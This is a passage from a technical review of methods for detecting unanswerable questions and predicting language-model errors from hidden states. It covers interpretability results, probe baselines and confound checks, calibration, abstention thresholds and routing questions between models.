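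For Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate other features that represent known people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "basketball". To test this, Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features while the model processed the question about Batkin. The model then named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

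The same mechanism can produce a confident error if the model recognises a name but can't retrieve the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. Some "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model refused to answer.

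Suppose the default push to refuse has a strength of 5. Recognition reduces that strength, and the model refuses if at least 2 remains.

| Name | Reduction from recognition | Remaining push to refuse | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | 0 | 5 | An apology |
| Michael Jordan | 5 | 0 | The right sport |
| Andrej Karpathy | 4 | 1 | A paper he did not write |

When a model is asked to name a paper by Karpathy, his familiar name suppresses the default refusal enough to allow an answer, even though the model cannot retrieve a title. The model then makes up a plausible one. A probe that detects only whether the name is familiar would wrongly classify the question as answerable, so a detector also needs a signal that the particular fact is available.

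The account is probably incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal range to get clear effects, and activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. Their tracing method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they published come from that quarter.

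Familiarity with names also helps identify only some unanswerable questions. A question about the first person to walk on Mars contains no unfamiliar name, since no such person exists, and everything it mentions is well known. If the default refusal depends mainly on recognition, such a question may switch it off. The maths problem with a missing race length does not require recalling a fact, so a signal that it is unanswerable would have to come from something other than familiarity.

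### Predicting disagreement from one pass

Some probes predict a measure of uncertainty instead of answerability. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to get most of the benefit of semantic entropy without sampling ten answers to every question. They sampled answers during training to calculate the semantic entropy that the probe had to predict, but the trained probe needed only one hidden state.

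They first labeled each entropy "high" or "low", choosing the threshold that minimized the squared differences within the groups. For example, entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.0 bits would be split between 0.2 and 1.8. They then trained a logistic regression to predict the label from a hidden state, either at the last token of the question or near the end of the answer. At the question's last token, the regression can give a score before the model writes anything.

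This training doesn't require known correct answers, since the labels come from the model's own samples. Kossen and colleagues found that semantic entropy probes predicted errors on new tasks better than accuracy probes, which learn from examples of right and wrong answers, but not as well as methods that sample many answers. They suggest that uncertainty is easier to read than truth because it is a property of the model, whereas truth depends on outside facts. *SEReDeEP* (2025), which builds these probes into a hallucination detector for systems that retrieve documents, reports that replacing sampling with a probe reduces precision by about 10 percent.

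The probe can also inherit the main weakness of semantic entropy, which is low whenever a model keeps giving the same made-up answer. A probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would treat such a question as safe. The tests used standard question-answering datasets and measured how well the probe predicted whether answers were correct, so they do not show how it handles questions with no answer.

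### Predicting whether the answer will be right

An accuracy probe uses the same procedure as an answerability probe, but each label records whether the model answered that question correctly. This makes it suitable for finding gaps in one model's knowledge.

Ferrando and colleagues found a single feature in the chat model Gemma 2B that separates right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73 on held-out questions. They looked at the last token before the reply, kept only questions the model tried to answer, and selected the feature whose activity differed most reliably between right and wrong answers across several kinds of named entity. In ordinary text, the feature is active in passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

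This result is useful because the feature predicted some of the errors that remained after the model had declined the questions it classed as too hard. But 0.73 is a moderate score, and the questions all asked for simple facts about films, cities and songs. The test excluded basketball players because the model refused almost all questions about them.

Lee and colleagues' difficulty probe for mathematics is related, but it predicts how difficult people rated a problem rather than whether a particular model will solve it. Its predictions rose with the ratings on new problems from DeepMath, the rated dataset that supplied its training data, and it gave much lower scores to primary-school problems from another dataset. Models solve fewer problems at higher ratings, so the predictions carry some information about accuracy, but they cannot show which of two equally difficult problems a model will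 get wrong.

Lee and colleagues also tried to show that specific attention heads produce the model's estimate of difficulty. In Qwen2.5-7B, they weakened four heads associated with easy problems and strengthened four associated with hard ones. The probe's average prediction for problems rated 3 rose from 2.7 to 3.8. But the same probe had helped select the heads, so the increase was nearly guaranteed.

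A stricter test used a separate probe and compared the selected heads with random ones. In Qwen, changing the selected heads to make problems seem easier lowered the predicted difficulty by 0.135, but changing random heads lowered it by 0.370. The selected heads had a clearly larger effect than random ones in a Llama model and in a version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. Changes meant to make problems seem harder mostly had no more effect than the controls. The hidden states contain readable information about difficulty, but these experiments don't clearly show which parts of the network produce it.

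## Checking what the detector responds to

A high AUROC shows that a detector separates two sets of questions, but not which difference between the sets it uses. If the unanswerable questions come from a philosophy forum and the answerable ones from a trivia quiz, a detector can score well by telling philosophy from trivia. Kamiński and colleagues tested for such explanations with six open models and six datasets, two for each ground of unanswerability. Their probes had an average within-dataset AUROC of 0.94 to 0.98, depending on the model. They ran six checks:

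| Check | False explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels | The procedure gives high scores even when there is nothing to find |
| Train a classifier on the words alone | The probe recognises vocabulary or topic |
| Use minimal pairs | The two classes differ in subject, style or difficulty |
| Remove the part of the hidden state that the words predict | The probe picks up vocabulary through the hidden state |
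| Test on another dataset | The probe recognises features of one source |
| Choose the layer without the test data | The best of many layers did well by luck |

### Shuffled labels

For this check, the researcher assigns the labels to the questions at random and repeats the whole procedure. The labels are now unrelated to the questions, so the AUROC on held-out questions should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher value points to a mistake, such as using the test labels during fitting. Kamiński and colleagues got 0.47 to 0.52 for every model and dataset.

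Probes trained on shuffled labels can still score above chance. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained probes to pick the best of several candidate answers. After training on shuffled labels, the probes still picked correctly in 33 to 42 percent of cases, although chance was 28 percent. Kirin did not find the cause, so he compared each probe with its own shuffled-label version instead of with chance. One of the weakest probes beat its shuffled-label version by only 6 percentage points.

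A shuffled-label control can also miss a common error, which is letting near-copies of the test examples into the training data. In earlier work, Kirin had made this error by building several examples from each source question and splitting them at random. A probe can then score well by remembering the near-copies. The control doesn't detect this if the researcher shuffles each example's label separately, because near-copies no longer share a label. Keeping all examples derived from one question on the same side of the split prevents the error.

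### A classifier that sees only the words

A word-only baseline shows how far vocabulary alone can go. The usual version represents each question by its TF-IDF weights (term frequency, inverse document frequency). In the simplest form, a word's weight in a question is

TF-IDF = (times the word occurs in the question) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of questions and n is how many of them contain the word. In a set of 600 questions, a word that appears in all of them has a weight of zero. A word that appears once in this question and in five others has a weight of log 100, or 4.6. A linear classifier then learns which words go with which label. It ignores word order and knows nothing about the language model.

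On SelfAware, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94, compared with about 0.995 for the probes. Because a list of word weights does nearly as well as the probes, their score alone doesn't show that the model recognises the limits of human knowledge. The word classifier also reached 0.94 on KUQ, and training it on either dataset and testing it on the other gave an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. KUQ therefore has the same flaw as SelfAware, a difference in source between the two classes, and doesn't control for it.

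TF-IDF is a weak baseline, so a probe that beats it may still be using only information in the question. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used a stronger one. They trained a classifier on question vectors from sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters, to predict which questions LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder is too small to store many facts and has no access to LLaMA's internal states. The classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

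One reason is that a model's accuracy varies by subject, and a classifier can recognise the subject from the question. When Seo and colleagues divided one of the datasets, ParaRel, so that no subject appeared in both the training and test questions, the sBERT classifier's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The score of a probe on LLaMA's hidden states fell from 0.89 to 0.70.

The probe's lead over sBERT therefore grew from 0.06 to 0.13. Seo and colleagues interpret this lead as the contribution of the model's awareness of its own knowledge, but a difference in AUROC measures that contribution only roughly. Information about the question can overlap with information about what the model knows, and sBERT may miss properties of a question that a larger encoder would detect.

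Seo and colleagues also object to the SelfAware dataset. "Do you like to go to the mountains?" is labeled "unanswerable" no matter how much the model knows about mountains, so sorting such questions requires reading comprehension rather than self-knowledge. This is a good objection to the dataset's name, but it matters less for a detector of unanswerable questions, which is meant to identify a property of the question.

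Question-only baselines don't always do well. In *FactCheckmate* (2024), classifiers given only the questions predicted hallucinations with about 50 percent accuracy, while classifiers given the hidden states exceeded 70 percent. How well the shortcut works depends on the dataset, so every new dataset needs its own baseline.

### Pairs, and hidden states without the words

The word classifier's AUROC was 0.24 on the minimal pairs in SUM and 0.48 on those in MuSiQue. The probes' AUROC was 0.44 to 0.72 higher across the mathematics and passage datasets, so it was at least 0.92 on MuSiQue. Vocabulary cannot account for a score that high, because the words hardly differ between the two classes.

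The 0.24 is well below chance, probably because of how the data were split. When the answerable version of the question about Suzanne's race is in the training data, the classifier learns to associate "Suzanne", "charity" and "kilometre" with the label "answerable". It then gives the edited, unanswerable version a low score. If the split separates many such pairs, unanswerable questions tend to score lower than answerable ones.

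This effect could hide a weak clue in the words, so the figure doesn't rule one out. Keeping both versions of a problem on the same side of the split would give a fairer baseline. The effect should also work against the probe, so it can't explain the probe's success.

TF-IDF also combines the question and the passage into one list of words, so it can't measure how many of the question's words appear in a single paragraph. A missing answer could change that number. MuSiQue's closely matched paragraphs limit this problem, but a count of shared words would be a useful extra baseline.

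SelfAware and KUQ have no pairs, so Kamiński and colleagues tried to remove the influence of vocabulary afterwards. They fitted a linear map from a question's TF-IDF weights x to its hidden state h, using only the training questions. They then subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on the remainder:

r = h − (A x + c)

Suppose one entry of the hidden state averages 3 for questions with the word "future" and 1 for the others. If a question contains that word and its entry is 3.4, subtracting the average of 3 leaves 0.4, the part that the word doesn't predict.

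After this step, the probes still separated SelfAware's two classes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, so they were using more than the presence of particular words. On the questions the word classifier got wrong, the AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. However, the map is linear and ignores word order, so it can leave traces of phrasing and genre in the remainder. It can also remove too much. If questions about the future are unanswerable because they are about the future, removing the effect of words that refer to the future also removes part of the real signal.

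### Another dataset, and a layer chosen in advance

To test whether a probe depends on features of one dataset, Kamiński and colleagues applied it unchanged to the others. They also kept the averages and standard deviations used to standardise the hidden states, so no information about the new dataset entered the detector.

| Trained and tested on | AUROC over six models |
|---|---|
| SUM and UMWP, both directions | 0.77–0.97 |
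| SQuAD 2.0, then MuSiQue | 0.84–0.90 |
| MuSiQue, then SQuAD 2.0 | 0.77–0.90 |
| SelfAware, then SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

The second row is the strongest evidence in the study. Different people wrote the two datasets by different methods, and the test questions are minimal pairs on which a word classifier fails. The probe still ranked most of the pairs correctly in all six models. It must have learned something about whether a passage supports an answer, or something correlated with that in both datasets.

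Good transfer between two datasets is weaker evidence that a probe detects unanswerable questions if the datasets share a flaw. A probe trained on SelfAware could also do well on KUQ by recognising trivia questions, as the word classifier did.

Probe transfer between different grounds for unanswerability depended heavily on the layer. At the layer Kamiński and colleagues chose for its average performance within four of the datasets, probes transferred between the mathematics sets and SQuAD 2.0 with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.94. When they included all six datasets in the choice, the best layer changed in three models, and the range widened to 0.38 to 0.94. The range between mathematics and MuSiQue was 0.17 to 0.90. A probe with an AUROC of 0.17 ranks most pairs of answerable and unanswerable queries in the wrong order, so these models have no single "unanswerable" direction that works at every layer.

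This variation makes it important to choose the layer without using the test data. A layer can score moderately well by luck alone. Suppose a model has 40 layers with no signal in any of them and independent errors. With 600 test questions, half of them unanswerable, the best layer would have an AUROC of about 0.55 on average. With 40 questions, it would be about 0.70. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real effect is smaller, but it can still be large on a small test set.

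Kamiński and colleagues repeated their analysis with each probe's layer chosen from its own training dataset. Average transfer between different datasets fell from 0.83 to 0.77 for Qwen3.6-27B and from 0.81 to 0.72 for Gemma 4 12B. They had decided in advance to treat the grounds as separate if average transfer was at most 0.65, or at least 0.20 below the within-dataset score. Four of the six models met this rule with the original layers, and all six met it with the layers chosen from the training datasets.

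They recorded such rules before running each analysis, which makes it harder to pick the most attractive result afterwards. The record is in their own repository, and they sometimes started the run only minutes after recording the rules. They also report changing one rule before its run.

### Does "nobody knows" have its own representation?

SelfAware probes fail on SUM, which suggests that models represent questions nobody can answer differently from problems with missing information. But the probes may have failed because they relied on the vocabulary of philosophical questions, which doesn't help with mathematics. If so, removing the part that can be predicted from words should improve transfer. The table shows AUROCs before and after the removal, where "mathematics" is the average over SUM and UMWP.

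| Model | SelfAware to SUM, before | SelfAware to SUM, after | SelfAware and KUQ, both directions, after | SelfAware to mathematics, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

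Transfer to SUM improved in every model, rising to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of them. In these models, vocabulary seems to have hidden a signal that both kinds of question share.

The last two columns test more directly whether "nobody knows" has its own representation. If it does, a SelfAware probe should work better on KUQ than on mathematics. It worked worse on KUQ in both Gemma models, and the difference was only about 0.02 in three others. Only Granite's results clearly fit a separate representation.

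Kamiński and colleagues also measured the angles between the datasets' difference-of-means directions. In all six models, the direction for "nobody knows" was 5 to 16 degrees further from the mathematics and passage directions than those two were from each other.

However, angles depend on the scale of the axes, so a direction in which all questions vary widely can dominate the comparison even if it is unrelated to answerability. Kamiński and colleagues whitened the hidden states, rescaling them so that questions varied equally in every direction. The extra angle then disappeared in three models and became slightly but reliably negative in the other three. Replacing SQuAD 2.0 with MuSiQue reversed the original result in both Gemma models.

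The evidence doesn't settle whether the representation is shared, because the answer changes with the model, the layer and the coordinates.

### Predicting errors in a looped model

Kirin applied similar checks to the prediction of wrong answers from Ouro-RLTT, a looped model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, so a probe can use four hidden states from every layer. Each test question gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Every question has a correct answer, which is sometimes "unknown".

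In an earlier test, the probe read everything up to the line with the final answer. Kirin later found that 56 percent of the usable responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and left out responses that a text-matching rule identified as already stating an answer. The table shows how well different predictors ranked the remaining 412 test responses, of which 45 were wrong.

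| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 |
| TF-IDF on the question and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Question length and number of reasoning steps needed | 0.686 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text | 0.770 |

The probe beat the word classifier but not DeBERTa, which saw only text. The difference of 0.012 between the probe and DeBERTa is far too small to favour either.

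The tie between DeBERTa and the probe is somewhat fragile. Ouro often continues writing after it has answered, and the original labels were based on its last answer. When Kirin used the first answer instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, also labelled by the first answer, the two were close again, at 0.701 for DeBERTa and 0.683 for the probe.

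Another test on the second set checked whether the probe only recognises hard questions. Token confidence and six features of the question, including its length and the number of reasoning steps, gave an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the hidden states raised the AUROC to 0.734, but the 95 percent interval for the gain (−0.006 to 0.109) includes zero.

Kirin then compared right and wrong responses to the same question, so differences in difficulty could not affect the result. The probe gave the right response the higher score in 74 percent of 73 pairs, and TF-IDF in 75 percent.

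Both may have detected that the model was about to answer early. In most pairs, the wrong response went on to state its answer sooner. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong response answered sooner, and 52 percent of the time otherwise. A similar test on school mathematics problems gave 53 percent, which is consistent with guessing. The within-question result has therefore been shown for only one kind of logic puzzle and one model, and much of it may come from the model's tendency to answer sooner when it is wrong.

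### If the text predicts as well

Such a tie shows that the probe and the text classifier extracted equally useful information with the training examples they had. It doesn't show that they did so in the same way, or that the probe reads only surface features of the text. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) points out that anyone with the model can reconstruct its hidden states by running it over the prompt and the response. A sufficiently capable text classifier could therefore match any probe in principle.

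The tie weakens claims about self-knowledge. If DeBERTa can predict Ouro's errors from the text, predicting them does not require access to Ouro's internal computation. DeBERTa still learned something about Ouro, because it was trained on labels marking which of Ouro's answers were right.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) gives further evidence that a detector does not need the hidden states of the model that wrote the text. It runs a second model over the text and trains a probe on that model's hidden states to detect hallucinations. A developer can therefore check the output of a commercial model whose internals are not available. The study did not train probes on the original models for comparison, so it does not show how much detection performance, if any, is lost by using another model's states. Performance was lowest on summaries, with AUROCs of 0.770 to 0.838.

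The useful measure for a developer is how much the hidden states add to the other available information. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured this in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They first combined five sources of information: the answer itself, its length and format, its text, the question, and signals from generation such as token probabilities and agreement between samples. They then added a probe's score and recorded the change in AUROC.

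| Llama-3.1-8B | Combined baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

In the first task, the model had to recall the catalogue number of a software weakness or an attack technique, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that did not exist. The hidden states alone did better here than on multiple-choice questions, but added much less. The same made-up numbers could appear in the training and test data, so a text classifier could learn which ones were false. For Qwen2.5-7B, a classifier using only the number reached an AUROC of 0.983.

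The gains differ partly because the baseline left little room for improvement on the first task. It ranked only 2.9 percent of pairs wrongly, so even a perfect detector could have gained no more than 0.029. The hidden states corrected about 14 percent of the wrongly ranked pairs on this task and 17 percent on the other, so by this measure they were similarly useful in both.

A probe that performs only as well as a text classifier may still be the better choice, because the model computes its hidden states anyway, while DeBERTa has to process the text separately. But the developer can't justify the choice by saying that the probe provides information that the text does not.

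### Recall or truth

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection. They accept that hidden states contain information about the model, but argue that this information mainly shows whether the model is recalling something it learned, not whether the result is true.

Barack Obama has strong links to Chicago. A model can use them to complete "Barack Obama studied in the city of" with "Chicago", which Cheang and colleagues count as correct. It can also use them to generate the false claim that he was born there. If the prompt is about the unknown Brenda Johnston, the model has no such links to use and may output "Portland". Cheang and colleagues call the false Chicago answer an associated hallucination and the Portland answer an unassociated one.

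The study tested LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B on 12,293 unfinished sentences based on facts from Wikidata. It classified each error by blocking the attention that carries information from the person's name to the end of the prompt, then measuring how much the next-token probabilities changed. An error was called associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers, and unassociated otherwise. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

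The table shows how well four signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in LLaMA.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The last row uses only the number of monthly visits to the subject's Wikipedia page, and it detects unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes do. Much of what looks like a model's knowledge of its own limits could therefore be a measure of how famous the subject is. Page visits do not help detect associated errors, which mostly concern well-known subjects and made up 14 percent of answers about the most popular third of subjects.

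Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors in a way that favours their conclusion. They classed errors as "associated" if they depended on the name as strongly as a typical correct answer does, so some resemblance in the hidden states was to be expected. They acknowledge this for the attention results, but point out that disturbing the hidden states also affected associated errors and correct answers similarly. An AUROC of 0.69 is also clearly better than chance, and the probe used only the last layer. The experiment supports their conclusion as qualified by "mainly", but does not show that hidden states contain no information about truth.

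*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Linear probes on a middle layer of three models scored 0.904 to 1.000 on four datasets, and Aiersilan describes what they detect as a signal of truthfulness. But these scores do not separate errors about famous subjects from errors about obscure ones, so they don't answer the objection. Aiersilan also did not compare the probes with a word-only classifier. Detectors based on repeated sampling scored at most 0.541, far below the 0.790 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy, which suggests the two studies tested quite different things.

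*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) is somewhat more favourable to internal signals. It defines one class of false answers, "semantic illusions", by inconsistency between samples and treats confabulations as a separate class. Among uncertainty-based methods, those that used internal states were the best at detecting confabulations, but this ranking doesn't show that the best method is good enough to rely on. The study also found that existing detectors respond most strongly to answers that openly express uncertainty, so a detector can seem effective because it recognises phrases like "I'm not sure".

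Other hidden-state scores respond to faults that have little to do with factual accuracy. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026), a score computed from an answer's sequence of hidden states detected irrelevant answers with an AUROC of 0.94 and incomplete ones with 0.83. For factual errors, the best score depended on the subject. Two scores reached 0.92 on the most severe errors in mathematics, while the best result was 0.75 for history and 0.65 for counting.

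The objection from recall is weaker when the answer should come from a supplied passage. Both versions of a MuSiQue pair contain the same question, so the names in it are equally famous and the model is equally likely to remember the answer, yet the probe still distinguished the versions. No comparable test rules out familiarity for questions without a passage, such as one about an obscure singer.

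### What the routing studies have not ruled out

Published tests of routing entropy have passed few of these checks, and none of them used minimal pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions. Li compared science questions with law and medicine questions, but the main baseline was output entropy, not a classifier of the questions' words. Fonseca and colleagues compared their routing signals with other uncertainty scores and with HaluNet. They tested on datasets other than the training dataset, which does test whether their combined detector transfers. But routing entropy on its own pointed in opposite directions in their two language models.

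Routing entropy is computed from a formula with no weights to fit, so shuffling the labels can only reveal problems in the choices made around it, such as its direction and pooling method. Choosing between the mean and the maximum over tokens, as Fonseca and colleagues did, is like picking the best layer, and researchers should do it before seeing the test data.

Controlling for word choice matters more for routers than for most signals, because routing in early layers depends heavily on individual words. A researcher could predict each layer's entropy from the question's TF-IDF weights and test only the part they don't explain, as Kamiński and colleagues did with hidden states. The baseline should also include the number of tokens, because mean routing entropy can change with length alone.

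For driving images, the equivalent of a word-only baseline is a small classifier that takes only the picture as input. A router might assign more even weights to an unfamiliar road because the scene is darker or more cluttered, and the classifier would show how much of the result those differences could explain.

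## Using the score to decline, ask or hand over

A working system has to act on one question at a time, so it needs more than a score that ranks questions well. The developer must also know how likely a question with a given score is to be unanswerable, how harmful each kind of mistake is, and what the system should do instead of answering.

### From a score to a probability

A probe fits its training questions so closely that its outputs are often too extreme to serve as probabilities, and an entropy is not a probability of error at all. Platt scaling handles both cases by passing the score s through a curve with two adjustable numbers:

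p = 1 / (1 + exp(A s + B))

The developer picks the A and B that make the labels of a held-out set of questions as probable as possible. With A = −2 and B = 1, for example, scores of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 become probabilities of 0.12, 0.50 and 0.88. As long as A is negative, the order of the questions stays the same, and so does the AUROC. If a signal ranks questions in the wrong direction, as routing entropy did on Gemma 4, the fit gives a positive A, which reverses the order.

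To check the result, the developer sorts new questions into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of its questions that are unanswerable. If only 60 percent of the questions with predictions near 0.8 are unanswerable, the detector is overconfident. *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for the Python library scikit-learn, describes this procedure.

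### When unanswerable questions are rare

Suppose a detector catches 80 percent of unanswerable queries and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others. How far a user can trust its alarms depends on how common unanswerable queries are:

| Unanswerable share of queries | True alarms per 1,000 queries | False alarms per 1,000 queries | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 75 | 84% |
| 10% | 80 | 135 | 37% |
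| 1% | 8 | 149 | 5% |

Most benchmarks contain equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, so their precision corresponds to the first row. A product whose users mostly ask answerable questions is closer to the other rows. AUROC does not depend on this mix, so the drop in precision is easy to overlook.

Calibrated probabilities also depend on the proportion of unanswerable queries. If the developer fitted Platt scaling on balanced data but one query in ten is unanswerable in use, the developer has to divide the odds p/(1 − p) by nine, which turns a probability of 0.90 into 0.50. This correction works only if the real queries in each class resemble those in the balanced data. Fitting the curve on a labelled sample of real queries is safer.

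Calibration can also fail when the type of question changes. Kamiński and colleagues built a gate that replaces the model's answer with a refusal when the calibrated probability reaches 0.5. They tested it on each kind of question with a probe trained only on the other kinds. For Qwen3.5-9B and Granite 4.1 8B, the gate replaced the answers to 94 to 99 percent of the maths problems and to none of the SQuAD 2.0 questions. Within single datasets, the probe still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases, but no single threshold worked for every dataset.

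With this gate, Qwen declined 86 percent of the unanswerable questions and 64 percent of the answerable ones. The test had equal numbers of each, and 57 percent of Qwen's refusals were right. If one question in ten were unanswerable, 13 percent would be right. A one-line instruction to abstain worked better than the gate in all four models tested, including when other thresholds were tried for Qwen and Granite.

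### Setting the threshold

The right threshold follows from the costs of the two mistakes. If the question is unanswerable with probability q, answering it has an expected cost of q × W, where W is the cost of a wrong answer. Declining has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R, where R is the cost of a needless refusal. The system should therefore decline when

q > R / (W + R)

The threshold is 0.1 if a wrong answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, and 0.5 if the two are equally bad. The formula assumes that the model answers every answerable question correctly. A refusal does less harm when the model would probably have made a mistake anyway, so a weaker model should decline at a lower threshold.

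*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) avoids this assumption by using the probability that the answer is correct. It proposes that tests state a confidence target t, award 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "I don't know", and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If a model is right with probability p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p exceeds t. A target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. For a target of 0.75, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.

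A model may not follow a confidence threshold stated in its prompt. Kumaran and colleagues found that, without a stated threshold, Gemma 3 27B abstained mainly when its confidence was below 38.6 percent. That would be the best threshold for someone who loses only 0.63 points per mistake. When they gave the model explicit thresholds, it gave too little weight to its own confidence. A rise of one percentage point in confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 percentage points in the threshold. An external gate applies the chosen threshold exactly, but it still depends on the quality of the score.

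Sometimes people or a slower system can check only a limited number of cases. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) trained probes on an early layer to predict whether a model would fail to recover the right answer from a corrupted prompt. Across five models, flagging the riskiest 10 percent of inputs caught 16.4 to 33.4 percent of the failures, and 57.6 to 76.6 percent of the flagged inputs were failures. These figures imply that the models failed on at least 17 percent of all inputs, so a smaller share of flagged inputs would be failures where failures are rare.

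### Choosing the action

A single probability that something is wrong does not identify the remedy, which depends on why the question cannot be answered:

| Situation | Useful action |
|---|---|
| A race of unknown length | Ask the user for the length |
| A passage that lacks the answer | Retrieve another document |
| A fact this model never learned | Search, or pass the question to a stronger model |
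| The first person to walk on Mars | Correct the premise |
| A question nobody can answer | Decline and explain why |

*PassiveQA* (2026) uses separate scores for confidence, missing information and ambiguity. Its system answers if confidence is high and almost nothing is missing, asks if missing information or ambiguity exceeds a threshold, and otherwise abstains. The conditions for answering and asking can both be met, since a model may be confident about one reading of an ambiguous question. Several of the underlying quantities are rough approximations in the current version.

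A simpler design uses one score to choose among all the actions. Nandakishor M (2025), in *Confidence-Aware Routing for Large Language Model Reliability Enhancement*, computes a confidence score before the model generates anything. The score is a weighted sum of three parts: how well the final hidden state matches a vector from a separate text encoder, how much the hidden states vary in the first half of the layers compared with the second, and the output of a small network trained on the final hidden state. The model answers by itself if the score is at least 0.75. The system retrieves documents if the score is from 0.55 to 0.75, uses a larger model if it is from 0.35 to 0.55, and asks a human to review the query if it is below 0.35.

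In the reported results, the system detected 74 percent of hallucinations, compared with 42 percent for the baseline. It had an F1 score of 0.82 and cost 1.6 times as much as the baseline. Retrieving documents for every query had a slightly lower F1 score, 0.80, and cost 2.8 times as much as the baseline.

The evidence behind these numbers is weak. The main model had only 360 million parameters, and the training set contained 72 examples, labelled by type of query rather than by whether the model answered correctly. Technical topics counted as high confidence, while personal questions and questions about the future counted as low. A classifier that saw only the words of the query might separate these types just as well, but Nandakishor M did not test one. The paper also gives two different recall figures for the full system, 0.74 and 0.80.

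One of the examples shows the limit of a single scale. The query "what is my personal email address" scored below 0.20 and went to human review, but a reviewer is unlikely to know the address either. Asking the user would be more useful, but it is not one of the four actions.

### Passing the question to another model

Mudgal's system handed questions from a small model to a larger one after sampling several answers. A probe can make this choice before any model has written a word. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained a probe for each model in a pool to predict whether it would solve a problem, and calibrated the predictions with Platt scaling. Their system picks the model with the highest value of

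p − λc

where p is the predicted chance of success, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, a set of competition problems, this matched the 92 percent accuracy of the most expensive option at about 70 percent lower cost. On 30 problems from a harder competition, it matched the best accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75.

All these problems have answers. The rule works poorly when a question has none. An invented example illustrates this, with λ = 0.2, a cost of 0.1 for the small model and a cost of 1 for the large one.

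| Question | Chance of success, small / large | Value, small / large | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 / 0.95 | 0.88 / 0.75 | Small model |
| Hard | 0.30 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.60 | Large model |
| Unanswerable | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.01 / −0.18 | Small model |

Neither model can succeed on the unanswerable question, so the rule chooses the cheaper one, which may well invent an answer. Adding "decline" as an option with a value of 0 would fix this example. In practice, the fix works only if the probes predict certain failure on unanswerable questions, and probes trained only on solvable problems may not do so.

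The probes also became less reliable as the models reasoned for longer. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B from low to high, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, but the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A probe with an extra non-linear layer still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information may remain in a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Alternatively, success may depend more on reasoning that happens after the probe is applied to the prompt.

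### When the facts arrive turn by turn

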